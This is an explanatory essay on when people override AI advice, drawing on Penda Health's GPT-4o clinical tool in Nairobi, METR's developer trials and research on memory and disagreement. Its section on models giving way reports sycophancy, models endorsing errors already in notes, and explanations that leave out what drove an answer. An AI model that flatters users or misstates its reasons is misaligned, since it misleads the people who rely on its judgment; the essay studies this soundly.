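At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship but is not a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check for mistakes. The check runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red warning pops up over the record, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

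An officer responds to a warning by editing the record, and the model then processes the notes again and returns a new colour. If the warning is about an antibiotic, the officer can remove the drug or add the finding that justifies it. Hospital software with a menu of override reasons usually just stores the reason, whereas this system uses it when reassessing the record.

Penda tested the tool at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, in a study of almost 40,000 visits. Half of the officers at each clinic, chosen effectively at random, had access to it. For the rest, the model ran in the background and nobody saw the colours, so the researchers could count the warnings these officers would have received. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the model's last response on at least one section was red.

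| Share of visits | Officers who saw the warnings | Officers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First response red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| First response red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

Seeing the warnings made little difference in the first weeks, but by the end it halved the share of visits left in red. Some warnings hidden from officers also cleared, probably because officers completed their notes as they normally would during the visit, so a cleared warning does not prove that the officer took the advice.

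### Why warnings stayed red

Penda's measure combines deliberate overrides with warnings that officers did not see or read, so it does not measure only disagreement with the model. Staff who watched officers at work found that many responses arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning about the prescription was of little use.

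Other officers had specific objections. One had typed in that the patient was vomiting up all medication, and complained that the tool still gave a red warning for injections. Another said that the tool marked treatment as incomplete when the patient needed only a single immediate dose. A system that accepts free text lets people add missing context, but its output may not take that context into account.

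*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports more reasons from interviews with 42 staff about an earlier version, which gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. Staff said the tool sometimes recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, or departed from national protocols on dehydration and diabetes. It could also mistake Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool had flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A sentence or two of local information could correct each of these mistakes.

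Some officers did not press the button when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that tools of this kind are less useful when users are overconfident, because they do not ask for help they could have used. A count of rejected warnings would miss this vague confidence. The later version runs automatically, partly for this reason.

To check whether the warnings were right, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the model's last response on that section. It includes the warnings that officers could not see.

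| Section of the record | Error rate when left in red | Error rate when left in green |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 33.6% |

Errors were more common under a red warning than under green in every area except tests, where they were about as common under both. Even for diagnosis, the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits left in red, so an officer who rejected such a warning may often have had good reason. But the physicians' ratings were an imperfect standard, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

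### Coaching and local guidelines

From March, Penda coached officers to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and managers encouraged officers to write their notes during the visit. Each officer learned how often they ended visits with the tool's rating still red and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them.

Penda had also adapted the model by sending it instructions with every case. These covered common local diseases, Kenyan guidelines, the clinics' own protocols, and examples of what deserved each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red warning. The first version gave too many red warnings for incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed that standard to suit the time its officers had. During the first month, Penda also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics could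 not perform.

In the first month, treatment errors were 4 per cent less common with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. From March onwards, they were 13 per cent less common, and the tool prevented about one for every 14 visits. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6 to 16 per cent. Officers also received fewer red warnings on their first attempt, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the model flagged them.

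The study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster responses and better instructions. Ranking people by their red warnings may also push them to accept bad advice, as child-protection staff in Pittsburgh sometimes did when managers discussed their override rates. An officer could reword the notes until the warning turned green without changing the patient's treatment. The physicians judged care from those notes, so better writing may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

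*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of whether such a tool helped patients. The trial involved 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

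The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but could have missed a smaller benefit. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. Fewer errors in the notes may have had little effect on patients within two weeks, since many common illnesses clear up even after imperfect treatment. The trial also gave officers no added incentive to follow the advice.

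A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases, but that figure covers all decisions, including those to follow the advice. Even if every outright refusal was unjustified, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following the advice fully or in part. Many officers may have accepted the easy parts of a recommendation and left out the important ones.

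### Programmers and the unwritten rules of a project

Programmers override a language model by discarding or rewriting its code, sometimes because the code conflicts with something about the project that nobody has written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this. The trial tested models from the first half of 2025, which are now far out of date, so its main result is only of historical interest, but the programmers' comments about context are still useful.

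Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks in advance, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Developers had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

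Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and all the developers said they had to modify its code. One explained that the model lacked information about the data the code would handle, so it could not account for an unusual older case that depended on a particular line. The developer described this kind of information as "very hard to give" to the model. Another said the model put changes in the wrong place, and compared it to a new contributor.

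Becker and colleagues call both complaints tacit knowledge, but the two are different. The developer could explain the purpose of the old line in a sentence, so that was missing context. The difficulty was foreseeing that the model would need this fact, out of thousands about a million lines of code. Knowing where a change belongs in a large project is closer to tacit knowledge, because an experienced programmer may recognise the right place without a rule for finding it.

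The trial does not show how often developers were right to reject the code, since nobody tested the discarded versions. The developers misjudged whether AI saved them time, so they could also have misjudged why it failed. Still, the slowdown was greater on tasks where they had the most experience, as one would expect if they knew things the model didn't. On unfamiliar work, the model could make up for knowledge they lacked. One developer estimated that a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project, would have taken three more hours without AI.

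By the end of 2025, the slowdown had probably turned into a speed-up. In a follow-up begun in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones, though both margins of error include zero. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its results probably underestimate the speed-up.

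AI now writes much of the code that programmers used to write. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, AI generates 75 per cent of Google's new code, which engineers then approve. At the payments company Stripe, software agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code. As a result, more of programmers' disagreements with the model arise when they review a finished change.

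Reviewing may have become the harder part of the job. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual output rose with AI. But review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. The data don't come from a controlled experiment or show how many of the bugs came from missing context, but they suggest that a reviewer who knows why an odd line matters has less time to notice that it is missing.

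### When a model gives way

A developer should be able to change the model's answer by explaining the odd line, but not by merely insisting that correct code is wrong. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. *Intelligence Without Integrity* found this weakness even in some of the most accurate models.

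The harm depends on how often people object to correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Its users object to 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones. They name a relevant fact in 50 of these 260 objections, 40 to wrong answers and 10 to right ones. In the other 210, they say only that they are sure.

| How the model responds | Correct final answers |
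|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 900 |
| Changes after every objection | 800 |
| Changes only when the user names a fact | 930 |
| Checks the fact, and finds that the 10 offered against right answers are false | 940 |

A model that gives way every time corrects 80 wrong answers and replaces 180 right ones with wrong ones. Users' insistence alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time should switch only when the ratio is above 9, but the objections that name a fact have a ratio of 36. A model that can't tell the two kinds of objection apart will either ignore useful corrections or accept a much larger number of bad ones.

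A specific objection can also be false, so a model that yields to anything that sounds like evidence is only a little safer. The model should look for the older data the developer mentioned, or run the code on it. When the user gives no reason, the model could recheck its work and ask what seems wrong. That question may turn an uneasy feeling into a specific disagreement, as the critical questions in the analysts' software can.

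Sometimes a person's insistence is enough reason for a model to follow an instruction. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people disagree with systems about plans, priorities and values as well as facts, and that each kind of disagreement needs a different response. If a programmer wants simple code and the model has optimised for speed, the programmer doesn't have to prove that simplicity is better. The model can write the simpler code and include a warning that it will run more slowly. Similarly, AI Consult leaves the decision to the officer, who can go ahead with a treatment while the warning stays red.

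A model can also confirm a user's mistake without any pressure. In their study of 1,469 visits with the earlier AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found that officers at least partly adopted 67 of 115 pieces of harmful advice (58 per cent). But where an officer's first notes contained a safety problem, the final notes reduced the danger in only 22 per cent of visits. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. An officer could "adopt" advice like this by changing nothing, so the two figures don't necessarily show that officers preferred bad advice to good.

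Users can't easily tell from a model's reply whether it changed its answer for the right reason. A model that answers "you're right, I overlooked the older data" may have switched because of the data or because the user sounded certain. Mirsky and colleagues note that models' explanations can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question several times and changing only whether the objection contains a true fact, a false one or none. They would need to count both the correct answers the model abandons and the errors it corrects, since a model that never changed its answer would abandon no correct answers but would also correct no errors.

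### What notes and memory can hold

Maintainers can record the purpose of an odd line of code in a file that the model reads before each task, so that developers don't have to explain it in every conversation. The file can also hold the project's rules on testing and style. In early tests by Becker and colleagues, AI agents often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. Such requirements suit written instructions because they apply to nearly every task and a reviewer can easily check them. Penda's list of local guidelines served the same purpose for its clinics.

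Obong'o and colleagues report that when Penda's team was preparing the earlier version of AI Consult, it found that very detailed instructions made the model's answers narrower and less accurate. Agweyu and colleagues describe a case in which the advice reflected the wording of the instructions rather than what the patient needed. Someone therefore has to choose which facts to include, and that choice depends on the experience that the notes are meant to replace. Notes also can't list every exception in advance, just as Meehl's formula had no entry for a broken leg.

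Some systems store what users tell them and reuse it in later conversations. Users then repeat themselves less, but the system has to determine how far each correction applies. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish feedback about a single action from feedback about a general preference. An officer who chooses an injection because one patient is vomiting has not expressed a preference for injections. If the system stores that choice as a preference, the next patient may get worse advice than if nothing had been stored. A stored fact can also go out of date, for instance when a project stops supporting the old data that made the odd line necessary. Recording who supplied each fact, when and why would help people find and delete it.

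Tacit knowledge is harder to store, but experienced programmers can show a model many examples of well-placed changes, and the model may learn a pattern that none of them could describe. Examples work less well when the skill depends on seeing, hearing or touching something that is never recorded. In three of the twelve patient-safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, AI Consult could not have helped because the officer had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left before care was complete.

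Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that can be a sign of a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with helping to catch something that would have been missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The model could point out a gap in the examination, but it received only text, so Njeri had to recognise the murmur before it could be entered.
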